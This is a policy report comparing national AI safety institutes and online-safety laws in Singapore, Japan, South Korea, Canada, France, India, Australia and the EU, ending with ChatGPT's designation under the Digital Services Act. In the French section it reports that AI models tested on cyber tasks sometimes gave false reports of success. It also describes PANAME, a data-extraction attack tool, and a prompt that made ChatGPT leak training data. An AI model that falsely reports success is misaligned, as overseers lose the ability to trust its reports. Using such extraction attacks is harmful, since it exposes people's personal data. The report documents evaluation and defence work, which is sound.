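Marketing-Interactive's *SG develops new tool to verify digital content and tackle deepfakes* reports that staff at some public agencies and media companies use Sleuth. CATOS had not yet decided whether to offer it to the public, because of concerns about accuracy and the computing infrastructure it would need. The concern about accuracy is justified, since a wrong answer could lead someone to dismiss a genuine video or trust a scam.

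### Who can give orders

The government has given powers over online content to several authorities, including IMDA and the new Online Safety Commission. Neither research centre can make a platform remove a deepfake.

IMDA supervises how large platforms deal with harmful content in general. Designated services such as Facebook and TikTok must moderate content, give users a way to report it and protect children (Koh, *OSRA, OCHA, POHA*, 2026). IMDA also publishes assessments of how well these services perform. In February 2025 its researchers found that platforms had failed to act promptly on more than half of legitimate complaints about problems such as cyberbullying and child abuse. That October the government introduced a bill to create a commission to help individual victims (Reuters, *New Singapore law empowers commission to block harmful online content*, 2025).

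The bill became the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025, and the Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026. So far the Commission deals with five kinds of harm: online harassment, online stalking, doxxing (exposing someone's private details), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. Eight more will follow in stages.

Victims of doxxing and the two kinds of image abuse can go straight to the commission. Victims of harassment or stalking must first report the content to the platform, and can go to the commission if the platform doesn't respond adequately within 24 hours. If the commissioner, Francis Ng, has reason to suspect harm, he can issue an order to the person who posted the content, the administrator of the online group or the platform. He might require a platform to disable access to a post or restrict an account. Disobeying an order is a criminal offence,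 according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026).

If a platform or administrator still refuses, the authorities can direct internet providers to block the site or page in Singapore and order app stores to stop distributing the platform's app there, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026). Without these powers, a foreign platform with no staff in Singapore might ignore a fine.

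People who disagree with a decision can ask the commissioner to reconsider it within 14 days, then appeal to an independent panel for a fee of S$200. Victims can also sue for the first five kinds of harm. If a claim over intimate images succeeds, the court must award at least S$5,000 for each image. The commission can help victims identify an anonymous abuser if they are considering such a claim.

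The commission handled more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment (Zachariah, 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*). That is about eight a day, enough to show that people know about the commission and want its help. The figure does not measure how many posts platforms removed or how quickly they did so.

### A deepfake and a dangerous model

Which authority handles a deepfake depends on its use. A fake sexual image can come under the commission's rules on intimate image abuse, and Ng has spoken about a case of AI "sextortion", in which an abuser threatens to publish such images. A deepfake used in an investment scam goes to the authorities responsible for the Online Criminal Harms Act, who can disable accounts linked to crime. GovTech's *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility* describes a separate law against digitally manipulated content that misrepresents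 election candidates.

| Case | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual image of a private person | Online Safety Commission; courts | Order the poster, administrator or platform to act; award damages |
| Deepfake investment scam | Authorities under the Online Criminal Harms Act | Disable the accounts involved |
| Manipulated video of an election candidate | Election authorities | Enforce the ban on such content |
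| Deepfake used to harass someone | Online Safety Commission; courts | Order the content's removal; issue protection orders |
| Model that could help someone make a biological weapon | Digital Trust Centre and IMDA | Test the model if they have access; warn the developer and the government |

So many laws could confuse victims. The commission tries to reduce this confusion with a "no-wrong-door" policy, under which agencies guide people who contact the wrong one to the right place. A deepfake that is neither sexual nor criminal, and does not amount to harassment, may fall outside the commission's first five categories.

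An article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) criticised Singapore's earlier laws because they apply only after someone has used a deepfake to do harm. The commission can act faster than a court, but it also usually acts only after a victim's report. It can give orders to the people who post content, administrators and platforms, but not to the company whose model produced the fake, unless that company also runs the service where the fake appears. The commission could therefore have a picture taken down while the model continues to produce similar ones.

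The gap is wider for dangerous models. If researchers at the Digital Trust Centre discover that a new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, they can tell the developer, IMDA and other countries' institutes, and they can publish a warning. But Singapore's online-safety laws concern content and conduct, and do not oblige a developer to give the centre access to a model, strengthen its safeguards or delay its release.

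The researchers could test an open-weight model without the developer's permission by downloading it and running it on their own computers, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's models. For other models, they would depend on ordinary customer access or an agreement. IMDA's participants tested models from developers including Anthropic, Cohere and Meta in 2024, so cooperation is possible, but a company can end it.

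IMDA is the most obvious candidate for stronger powers. It describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveler" that helps everyone take part in digital life. It counts AI among the subjects it regulates, but much of its AI work helps companies. Besides the sandbox, it offers AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit described in IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. Companies may be more willing to show their problems to an agency that helps them. If IMDA later had to punish the same companies, it could face a conflict between promoting the industry and regulating it, as the EU's AI Office might.

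Nate Persily, a Stanford professor who spoke at the CATOS launch, gave a reason governments have found it easier to regulate platforms than models. Three big companies dominate social media, he said, whereas some 60,000 versions of open AI models were available. His argument is strong for deepfakes, because a scammer can choose from many adequate models, but weaker for the most dangerous abilities, which tend to appear first in a few leading developers' models. A law could apply to those developers alone, as the AI Act's systemic-risk rules do, although copies of open-weight models would remain hard to control.

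### A principle or the history of research funding?

Most of the two centres' projects fit a division in which the Digital Trust Centre examines AI systems and CATOS examines the content that people encounter online. But the government does not seem to have started from this division.

At the CATOS launch, Teo said Singapore needed its own research so that the government could understand how harm spreads online and how the design of services contributes to it. The government also needed to detect risks, find out which remedies work and take account of local conditions. She gave these reasons for both centres and called CATOS "equally important and complementary". They are good reasons to do research in Singapore, but they do not explain why one centre should work on models and another on content.

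She listed the Digital Trust Centre's subjects as data sharing and computation, digital identity, and algorithms that evaluate whether systems are trustworthy. She did not describe it as an AI safety institute either. IMDA designated it as Singapore's AI safety institute one week later. Officials may already have been preparing the designation, but the centre had begun with a different purpose almost two years earlier.

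The centres' funding supports the same explanation. Both grew out of the government's Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 plan, under which a public research funder supports projects at existing institutions. A*STAR was a natural host for CATOS because it already had researchers who analysed emotions in text and detected manipulated videos. The Digital Trust Centre already worked on evaluating systems, which made it a convenient choice when Singapore needed an institute to join the international network.

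The work also overlaps more than a planned division would suggest. The Digital Trust Centre lists "content assurance" among the AI safety institute's four areas of interest, although checking whether content is authentic is one of CATOS's main tasks. A third body, HTX, the science and technology agency for the police and other security services, has its own deepfake detector, AlchemiX, which it showed to the prime minister in October 2024 (Lim, 2024, *AlchemiX in the spotlight at Smart Nation 2.0 launch*). In May 2026, HTX (2026) announced a partnership with the software company Adobe on verifying images and documents, two years after CATOS signed an agreement with Adobe on tracing the origin of content.

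Some duplication may be useful, because police need evidence for investigations while a newspaper needs to check a video before its deadline. The government also sees deepfakes as a security problem. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in March that bad actors could use generative AI for hostile information operations. Still, if ministers had divided the work by subject, they would probably have given deepfake detection to one body or explained why three should do it.

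The history of research funding therefore explains the two centres better than a principle does. It does not explain why Singapore has strong powers over platforms but no powers over model developers comparable to the EU's. Teo's account of law-making is more helpful here, as she said Singapore adds rules step by step "instead of relying on big-bang legislation". Parliament followed the 2019 and 2022 acts with one on online crime in 2023, and added the commission after IMDA had documented how platforms neglected complaints.

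This approach lets the government learn from problems before it writes rules, but it works best when early harm is limited. Officials can count unanswered complaints and then tighten the law, but they could not safely wait for the first biological attack assisted by an AI model. Singapore has sometimes acted earlier, and its Cybersecurity Act of 2018 was among the first laws to protect critical computer systems. The government could act early on AI too by requiring tests of the most capable models, but the Digital Trust Centre would then need more specialists in dangerous capabilities than it needs for its present language and agent testing.

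## Other national arrangements: Japan, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia

Singapore turned an existing research centre into its AI safety institute, and several other governments have built on organisations they already had. Japan, South Korea and Canada each attached an institute to one or more larger bodies. France and India each linked organisations in a network with no central laboratory. Australia opened an institute in its industry department in June 2026. None of the six can fine a developer, so they most resemble the dedicated institutes. But most are much smaller than the British one, and some rely on people who work mainly for another employer. France's network is the hardest to classify because its members include the state's specialists in online platforms.

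### Japan: a small secretariat for many ministries

The secretariat of Japan's AI Safety Institute is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which is under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in its work. Sharing the institute can save each of them from hiring its own scarce specialists. For instance, a ministry that wants to know whether hospitals can safely use a chatbot could start from the institute's test methods.

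The secretariat is small for so many partners. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, compared with about 200 at the British institute in September 2025, 90 of them specialists. Some of the 31 also hold posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute, so the number of full-time staff is lower. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO.

The Cabinet Office put the Japanese institute's supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 at ¥380 million and the British institute's initial funding at about ¥20 billion. The Japanese figure is about 2% of the British one, but this exaggerates the difference because it compares a single top-up with the money that launched Britain's taskforce. Officials still concluded that Japan was far behind. A draft government plan of December 2025 called for "immediately" doubling the Japanese institute's staff, according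 to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. That would bring it to about 60 people, less than a third of the British total.

With so few staff, the institute has concentrated on methods that others can use. It has published a guide to what an AI safety evaluation should cover and another on red-teaming. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (March 2026) also describes its work on international standards and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), lists the institute's purpose as research, standards and evaluation methods.

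The institute is also improving its "evaluation environment" for testing AI. It set up a task force of Japanese and foreign organisations with experience of building and running AI systems, which spent fiscal 2025 identifying problems with the current version and considering new functions. In April the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) said it wants to avoid both unsafe AI that harms users and society, and safe AI that is so inconvenient that users give up on it or so expensive to make safe that the business fails. Weighing these two outcomes is sensible for an office assistant that refuses too many harmless requests, but a good deal of inconvenience would be worth accepting for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

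### South Korea: a place in the law, but no power to punish

South Korea's AI safety institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research organisation. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the government set up the institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The Act took effect in January 2026 and makes the institute responsible for researching and analysing AI safety risks.

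The Korean institute is more secure than the American centre because its legal basis is in the Act, which only the National Assembly can amend. Officials have changed the American centre's name, purpose and reporting lines without legislation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act separates research from enforcement. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version (2026), Article 12 covers the AI safety institute, Article 40 covers fact-finding investigations and Article 43 covers administrative fines. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies can be fined if they disobey a corrective order, refuse a government inspection or fail to appoint a representative in South Korea when required. The ministry has promised a one-year grace period, so the first fines are unlikely before 2027.

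South Korea has two organisations doing the work that the EU combined in the AI Office. If ETRI's researchers found a serious weakness in a model, they could tell the ministry, which could investigate and order the company to correct it. The researchers would not have to run the legal case, and a company might speak to them more openly than to an inspector. But the arrangement works only if the ministry's officials understand the findings and act on them, and no enforcement case has yet tested whether they would.

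Korean officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months. The two laws share a weakness, since both use the amount of training computation to decide which models need extra precautions.

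ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises this criterion as a poor predictor of risk. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, wanted lawmakers to drop the criterion and let the institute evaluate AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings. ITIF also proposed replacing much of the paperwork for such systems with measurable results set by the ministry responsible for each sector.

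The proposal to test systems after release is good. A study of a bank would show if staff were accepting a system's credit decisions without reading them, which a laboratory test may miss. The proposal would be weaker as a replacement for the duties on the most advanced models, because some harms are too serious to wait for. The institute's recent work also leans towards realistic use, since the agent tests it designed with Singapore's institute included customer service tasks.

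### Canada: a government office and funded research

The Canadian government announced its institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, after promising C$50 million for AI safety that April. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) describes how the work is divided. The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, leads the institute. The National Research Council, the government's main research organisation, carries out projects the government chooses. CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists in Canada and abroad, runs a separate programme in which researchers propose the questions.

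CIFAR's programme has C$27 million, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). This probably comes out of the C$50 million, in which case more than half of that money goes to research outside government. A committee guides the programme, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the national AI institutes in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton.

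The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026). In February 2026 it put C$1 million into four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). Each project can receive up to C$165,000 a year. If all four received the maximum, the money would last about 18 months.

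These sums can support several good research groups, but they don't give the government a team that can test a new model the week before its release. Academics are also free to choose other subjects. At the start, the programme's directors told Lowey that they would focus on known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. The alignment projects may have widened the range of risks the programme covers.

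The government's half of the institute is closer to the British model. Its staff run joint tests with other countries' institutes and write guidance for developers, users and the public, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. In July 2026 they published advice on what evaluators should share about their tests. A score means little if readers don't know how many attempts the model had or which tools it could use.

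The institute's official purpose is to improve scientific understanding of the most advanced AI systems and provide tools against their risks, according to the Government of Canada's briefing note for ministers, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The note presents safety as a condition for public trust in AI. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 emphasises the economic benefits of adopting the technology, according to Réseau d'analyse stratégique's *Quels avantages ou risques en matière de sécurité avec l'IA?* (2026). The argument that safety builds trust may help safety research while ministers believe that distrust is holding back adoption. It would be less reliable support if testers found a danger in a product that businesses were eager to use.

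### France: four state bodies under one name

The French government inaugurated its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before the AI summit in Paris. It did not build a new laboratory. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the main national bodies already working on the subject. There are four:

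| Member | What it does elsewhere |
|---|---|
| ANSSI | Protects state and critical computer systems as the national cybersecurity agency |
| Inria | Carries out research in computer science |
| LNE | Measures and tests products as the national metrology laboratory |
| PEReN | Analyses digital platforms for ministries and regulators |

Two government departments steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which includes ANSSI, represents security, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry, represents business. The institute therefore has the same mixture of aims as the AI Office, which has to both promote and oversee AI.

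Among the members, LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations, of systems ranging from language processing to robots (LNE 2025). Inria contributes research. In September 2026 it launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, under the state's France 2030 investment plan (LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026)). This is more than the US centre's yearly allocation, but it is for research and may cover several years.

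### What PEReN contributes

PEReN is the French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms. The government created it by a decree of 31 August 2020, and Article 36 of a 2021 law on access to cultural works online now also covers its work. It answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs, and the DGE handles its administration and finances. In 2021 PEReN had about twenty specialists in data analysis, source code and algorithms.

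The idea behind PEReN is that such people are scarce, and a regulator may need them badly for one case and not at all for the next. A shared team can work for several regulators in turn. It also builds tools, helps officials draft rules and does some exploratory research of its own.

Under an agreement with France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, PEReN's specialists can help analyse data and source code and audit algorithms during investigations. The authority can also appoint them as external rapporteurs, who help to prepare a case. If the authority suspected a shopping platform of placing its own products above better offers, for example, PEReN's staff could examine how the ranking worked and measure its effects. The authority would then decide whether the company had broken the law.

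PEReN therefore cannot punish companies, but its work can end up in the files of an authority that can. The British and American institutes are further from enforcement, since their findings normally go first to the developer.

PEReN can also collect data from digital services itself for its experiments, using automated methods set out in a decree of 27 August 2025 (French government (2025)). This can let it see what a service shows its users without relying on the company's own account. This access is much weaker than the Commission's right to inspect a model's weights, and it would be of little use for a model not yet available outside the company.

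Methods for studying online platforms also work quite well on AI. Researchers studying a recommendation system send it many controlled inputs, record the outputs and look for patterns, and evaluators do much the same with chatbots. INESIA's work on information manipulation draws on both fields. Its researchers measure how AI models respond to narratives in public debate, and their results help officials detect foreign manipulation campaigns. If a foreign government spread a false story through hundreds of websites, platform specialists could trace how it spread while model testers checked whether chatbots had started to repeat it.

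Singapore would have to bring two centres together for such a project, whereas INESIA already has both kinds of specialist among its members. But France has combined only the expertise, and separate authorities still enforce the rules on platforms, data protection and competition. The Commission enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. INESIA's research supports the Act's implementation, but the institute has no say over fines.

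### Do the four members work together?

INESIA presented its work at a public event on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described that day's publications as the institute's first, so the institute took almost two years to publish. The work covers cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and information manipulation. Three of these closely match risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess.

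The main publication, on cybersecurity, was a joint technical report by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN. The researchers gave AI models tasks that included work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and on a replica of a road tunnel, where models took control of the ventilation fans. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) reported that the models also failed often and sometimes produced false reports of success.

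Evaluators who relied on a model's own report could conclude that it had broken into a system when it had not, so they need to check the fans directly, or whatever else the model was supposed to change. False claims cause a similar problem for defenders, since a model that reports imaginary flaws in a program wastes the time of the people who have to repair it.

Three INESIA members also worked with CNIL, France's data protection authority, on PANAME, a free software library that attacks a model to test whether it has retained personal data from its training. CNIL is not an INESIA member. Lausson (2026) recalled in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that people had once got ChatGPT to reveal data simply by making it repeat the word "poem". A company can use the library to check its own model, and CNIL could use the same kind of test when examining whether a company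 has protected people's data. A regulator, a security agency and platform specialists worked together on this tool, which is rare in other countries.

The members cooperate in practice, but it is harder to tell how much of this is due to INESIA. ANSSI had already led an analysis of cyber risks to AI with CNIL, Inria, LNE, PEReN and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. Nineteen countries co-signed it, and it formed the basis of a crisis exercise linked to the Paris summit (ANSSI, 2025). The summit took place less than two weeks after INESIA's inauguration, so the partners must have started the analysis before the inauguration.

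INESIA's members also remain separate organisations, with their own staff and legal status. LNE, the member with the longest record of testing AI, was not among the publishers of either the cybersecurity report or PANAME. That may be a sensible division of work, since both projects depended more on knowledge of attacks than on measuring products, but it suggests that INESIA is closer to a programme of shared projects than to a single laboratory.

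The name may become more useful as the work grows, because it gives foreign institutes one French partner and lets the SGDSN and the DGE set common priorities. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* says the priorities for 2027 include better evaluation methods, French expertise in attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and following how experts diagnose incidents. Expertise in attacking AI systems could also help the AI Office, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

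### India: a hub that recruits its spokes

India's institute is also a network, but whereas France joined four state bodies with established roles, India invites universities, companies and public agencies to apply. The institute grew out of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that began in March 2024 under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. IndiaAI describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which a central office coordinates the partners, who carry out the research.

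Under a call that closed in June 2025, each partner has to set up its own Safety Institute cell to do the work it receives (fundsforNGOs). The mission had already chosen eight projects on responsible AI by then. According to India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the research is to use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity.

A network suits that purpose because universities across India already employ many people who can judge a chatbot's answers in the country's major languages. A single laboratory in Delhi would struggle to hire people for all of those languages. The hub's difficulty is making the results comparable. If one cell tests a model's medical advice in Tamil and another tests it in Hindi with easier questions, the government can't tell whether the model is really worse in Tamil.

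The institute's partners develop tools and frameworks, while legal duties come from separate rules, as in Singapore. India's IT Rules of 2021 require social media platforms to act promptly against misinformation and deepfakes, and platforms that fail to meet their obligations become liable. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) presented the rules and the institute as parts of one policy.

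### Australia: an adviser that sounded like a regulator

Australia joined this group late. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, announced its AI safety institute in November 2025 as part of a wider AI plan meant to spread the technology's economic benefits and keep Australians safe. He said the institute would operate from his department and advise the government.

Australia's AI Safety Institute was first described as a body that would "ensure AI companies comply with Australian laws", according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. That sounds like a regulator's job, but AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that Ayres later clarified that the institute would advise, not regulate. An institute can help with compliance by testing products for the responsible authority, and Australia's now lists supporting regulators as one of its three goals, along with testing new models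 and shaping AI's development and governance. A separate eSafety Commissioner has powers over harmful online content.

Ayres also faced doubts about whether officials inside his department would be independent enough. He said he expected "frank and fearless advice" from them and compared the arrangement with those in Britain and Canada. The comparison with Britain is only partly reassuring, because the British institute has built its reputation on a large technical staff and regular publication, and an institute inside a department might have neither.

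On its budget, Australia is unlikely to reach the British level for now. The website Failure First lists the budget as A$29.9 million and cites a survey by the think tank Good Ancestors in which 77% of 139 AI safety professionals recommended an operating budget of at least A$25 million. The respondents have an interest in more funding because they work in the field. Still, if the A$29.9 million has to last several years, the annual amount will fall well short of their minimum.

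The Australian government named Kate Conroy as the first head of its AI Safety Institute in May 2026. Australia's ABC News (2026) reported that in the same month the government signed a memorandum with Britain on sharing information about AI's abilities and risks and on joint research into testing. The institute began work on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. The agreement could help Australia more than a few extra staff would, because British testers often get access to models before their release. But when Britain loses access, as it did in September, Australia may lose a source of early information.

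### The six arrangements compared

The institutes differ most in how their findings can reach people with the power to act. In South Korea, the same Act covers both the institute and the ministry's fines. In France, PEReN already works for regulators. The institutes in Japan, Canada, India and Australia depend on officials or companies choosing to use their advice.

| Country | Host or members | Legal basis | Staff or money | Power over developers | Recent output |
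|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, with 12 ministries and agencies and five other organisations | Government decision | 31 staff in 2025, some part-time; plan to double | None | Status report and plans for a better evaluation environment, spring 2026 |
| South Korea | ETRI | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | – | None; the ministry can investigate and fine | Agent tests with Singapore |
| Canada | Industry department, National Research Council and CIFAR | Government decision | C$50 million promised in 2024; C$27 million for CIFAR's programme | None | Guidance for evaluators, July 2026 |
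| France | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, under the SGDSN and the DGE | Government decision; PEReN has its own decree and a place in a 2021 law | Members' own staff; €13.5 million for Inria's research programme | None as an institute; PEReN assists regulators | Cybersecurity report, December 2026 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with universities, companies and public agencies | Government programme | Eight projects in the first round | None | Tools and frameworks from partners' projects |
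| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | A$29.9 million | None; supports regulators | Memorandum with Britain, May 2026 |

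## Where AI oversight and online-safety oversight meet: chatbots under two sets of rules

France's INESIA brings model testers and platform specialists together for joint projects. The European Commission also employs both, but in separate teams that enforce separate laws. ChatGPT now comes under both laws. The AI Act applies to OpenAI's models, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission put the chatbot itself in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), alongside services such as Google Search, TikTok and Wikipedia.

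### 45 million users

The DSA sets basic duties for online intermediaries, which are companies that carry or store other people's information, or help users find it. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have further duties once the Commission designates them. Companies have to publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission starts from these figures when it decides which services to designate.

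*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) states that OpenAI reported 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to 30 September 2025. The figure had reached 159.1 million by the time of the designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, which had been the only two search engines in the top tier. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them.

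OpenAI's figures count only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. Under the DSA, an active user of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees indexed information in response. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter is not counted if it answers without searching the web. Users no longer have to turn search on, because ChatGPT runs it automatically for some questions, so the count depends on OpenAI's design choices as well as on users' habits. This hardly matters for ChatGPT, which is at three and a half times the threshold, but it could matter for a smaller chatbot near the threshold.

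The Commission took more than ten months to act on OpenAI's first user figure. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reports that Virkkunen, replying to members of the European Parliament, said she hoped to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026. The number of users was never in doubt, so the delay probably came from the harder question of what kind of service ChatGPT is.

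### Why a search engine?

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject. It may return results "in any format", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The European Commission's published reasoning is very short. According to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web".

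Tobias Mast, a media law researcher in Hamburg, considers this defensible. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) points to the words about format and to the many people who use chatbots as search engines. Recital 119 in the AI Act's preamble supports his view. Its example of AI providing a search engine is a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer. OpenAI did not contest the description. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as a search engine with basic DSA duties in its transparency reports since 2024.

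The best objection to the designation is that search is only part of ChatGPT. Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, raised it before the designation in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025). ChatGPT can search and cite its sources when someone asks for the candidates in a local election, but it may not search at all if the same person then spends an hour discussing how to vote. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* uses a similar example to argue that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered.

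Lorente and Gardhouse try to meet this objection by also treating answers drawn from the model's training data as search, because they serve the same need for information. This stretches the definition far. A user who asks for a poem or for comfort after a quarrel isn't trying to find a website, and the model can't always trace information from its training to a source.

The other possible label was "online platform", which the DSA reserves for services that store users' content and spread it to the public. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the label fits them badly. It is a better fit for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build and can offer to others. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, with the duties of both.

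The Next Web gives another reason to avoid the platform label. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal content that their users post until they know about it, and OpenAI might have claimed the same protection for what ChatGPT writes. This risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because the DSA's hosting exemption covers information that a user provided, and ChatGPT writes its own sentences. The search-engine label doesn't entirely remove the risk, because search engines are intermediaries too. If they are hosting services, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, OpenAI could make much the same claim under its current label.

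A more definite drawback of the label is that two of the DSA's protections don't cover ChatGPT. Article 25 forbids manipulative interface design and Article 28 requires a high level of safety for minors, but both apply only to online platforms. The Commission therefore has to rely on the DSA's broader duties about systemic risk to protect teenagers who use ChatGPT.

### What changes in January 2027

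OpenAI has four months from notification of the decision to comply, a deadline the Commission gives as January 2027. It must assess the systemic risks of its service, take reasonable and effective measures against them, and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also set up a compliance department separate from its other operations and publish regular reports on content moderation. The Commission supervises this work with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, double the AI Act's limit for providers of general-purpose models.

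Some of the new duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, gives the example of the rule that users must have at least one way of receiving recommendations without profiling. A video site could offer a list of popular videos. ChatGPT users can turn off the memory that carries personal details between conversations, but someone who mentions a divorce and a bad back in one long conversation will still get replies shaped by both. A chatbot that ignored such details would be of little use.

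Advertising raises a similar question. In August 2026, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users in Europe advertisements matched to the topic of their conversation, and it must now publish a searchable archive of them. Advertisers give OpenAI hints about which conversations they want their advertisements to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints, because they could show whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations about illness. OpenAI could reply that the DSA requires it to disclose how advertisers target groups of people, which doesn't cover targeting by topic. The Commission can settle this by issuing guidelines.

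Researchers may gain the most. Academics who pass a vetting procedure can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to public data. Little of ChatGPT's data is public, so useful studies will depend on vetted access. Researchers will also need ways to protect people who have confided in the chatbot. Early experience with other services is discouraging. PPC Land reports that Germany's national DSA authority had received eight applications for data access by the end of 2025, six of which the researchers withdrew.

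### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

OpenAI must now assess "systemic risk" under two laws that use the term differently. The AI Act defines it in Article 3(65), while the DSA leaves it undefined and instead lists, in Article 34, the risks that companies must consider.

| | AI Act, Article 3(65) | DSA, Article 34(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the risk | The "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | The design, functioning or use of a service and its related systems |
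| Harm | A significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being |
| Scale | The harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through products built on the model | The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
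| Company responsible | The model's provider | The service's provider |

The two laws list many of the same harms but differ most clearly on the source of the risk. *AI Act and DSA*, an analysis of how the two laws affect innovation, traces the AI Act's risks to what a model can do before anyone builds a product on it, and the DSA's risks to the way people use a large service. A very capable model with a thousand customers can therefore carry systemic risk under the AI Act but fall outside the DSA's top tier, while a weak chatbot with 50 million users could fall within that tier without carrying systemic risk under the AI Act.

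Neither law uses "systemic risk" in the banking sense of a danger that one failure will bring down others. According to a commentary that appears beside the DSA Observatory's *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective*, a 2025 EU judgment rejected the comparison with finance and treated the DSA's systemic risks as large-scale risks to society. Under both laws, the company first assesses its own risks, and officials then check the assessment. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* treats this as a distinctive method of regulation that the two laws share.

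Recital 118 of the AI Act links it to the DSA in a way that could help OpenAI. When a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to it, and officials should presume that the company has fulfilled the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. ChatGPT's designation may have made this presumption apply to OpenAI's models.

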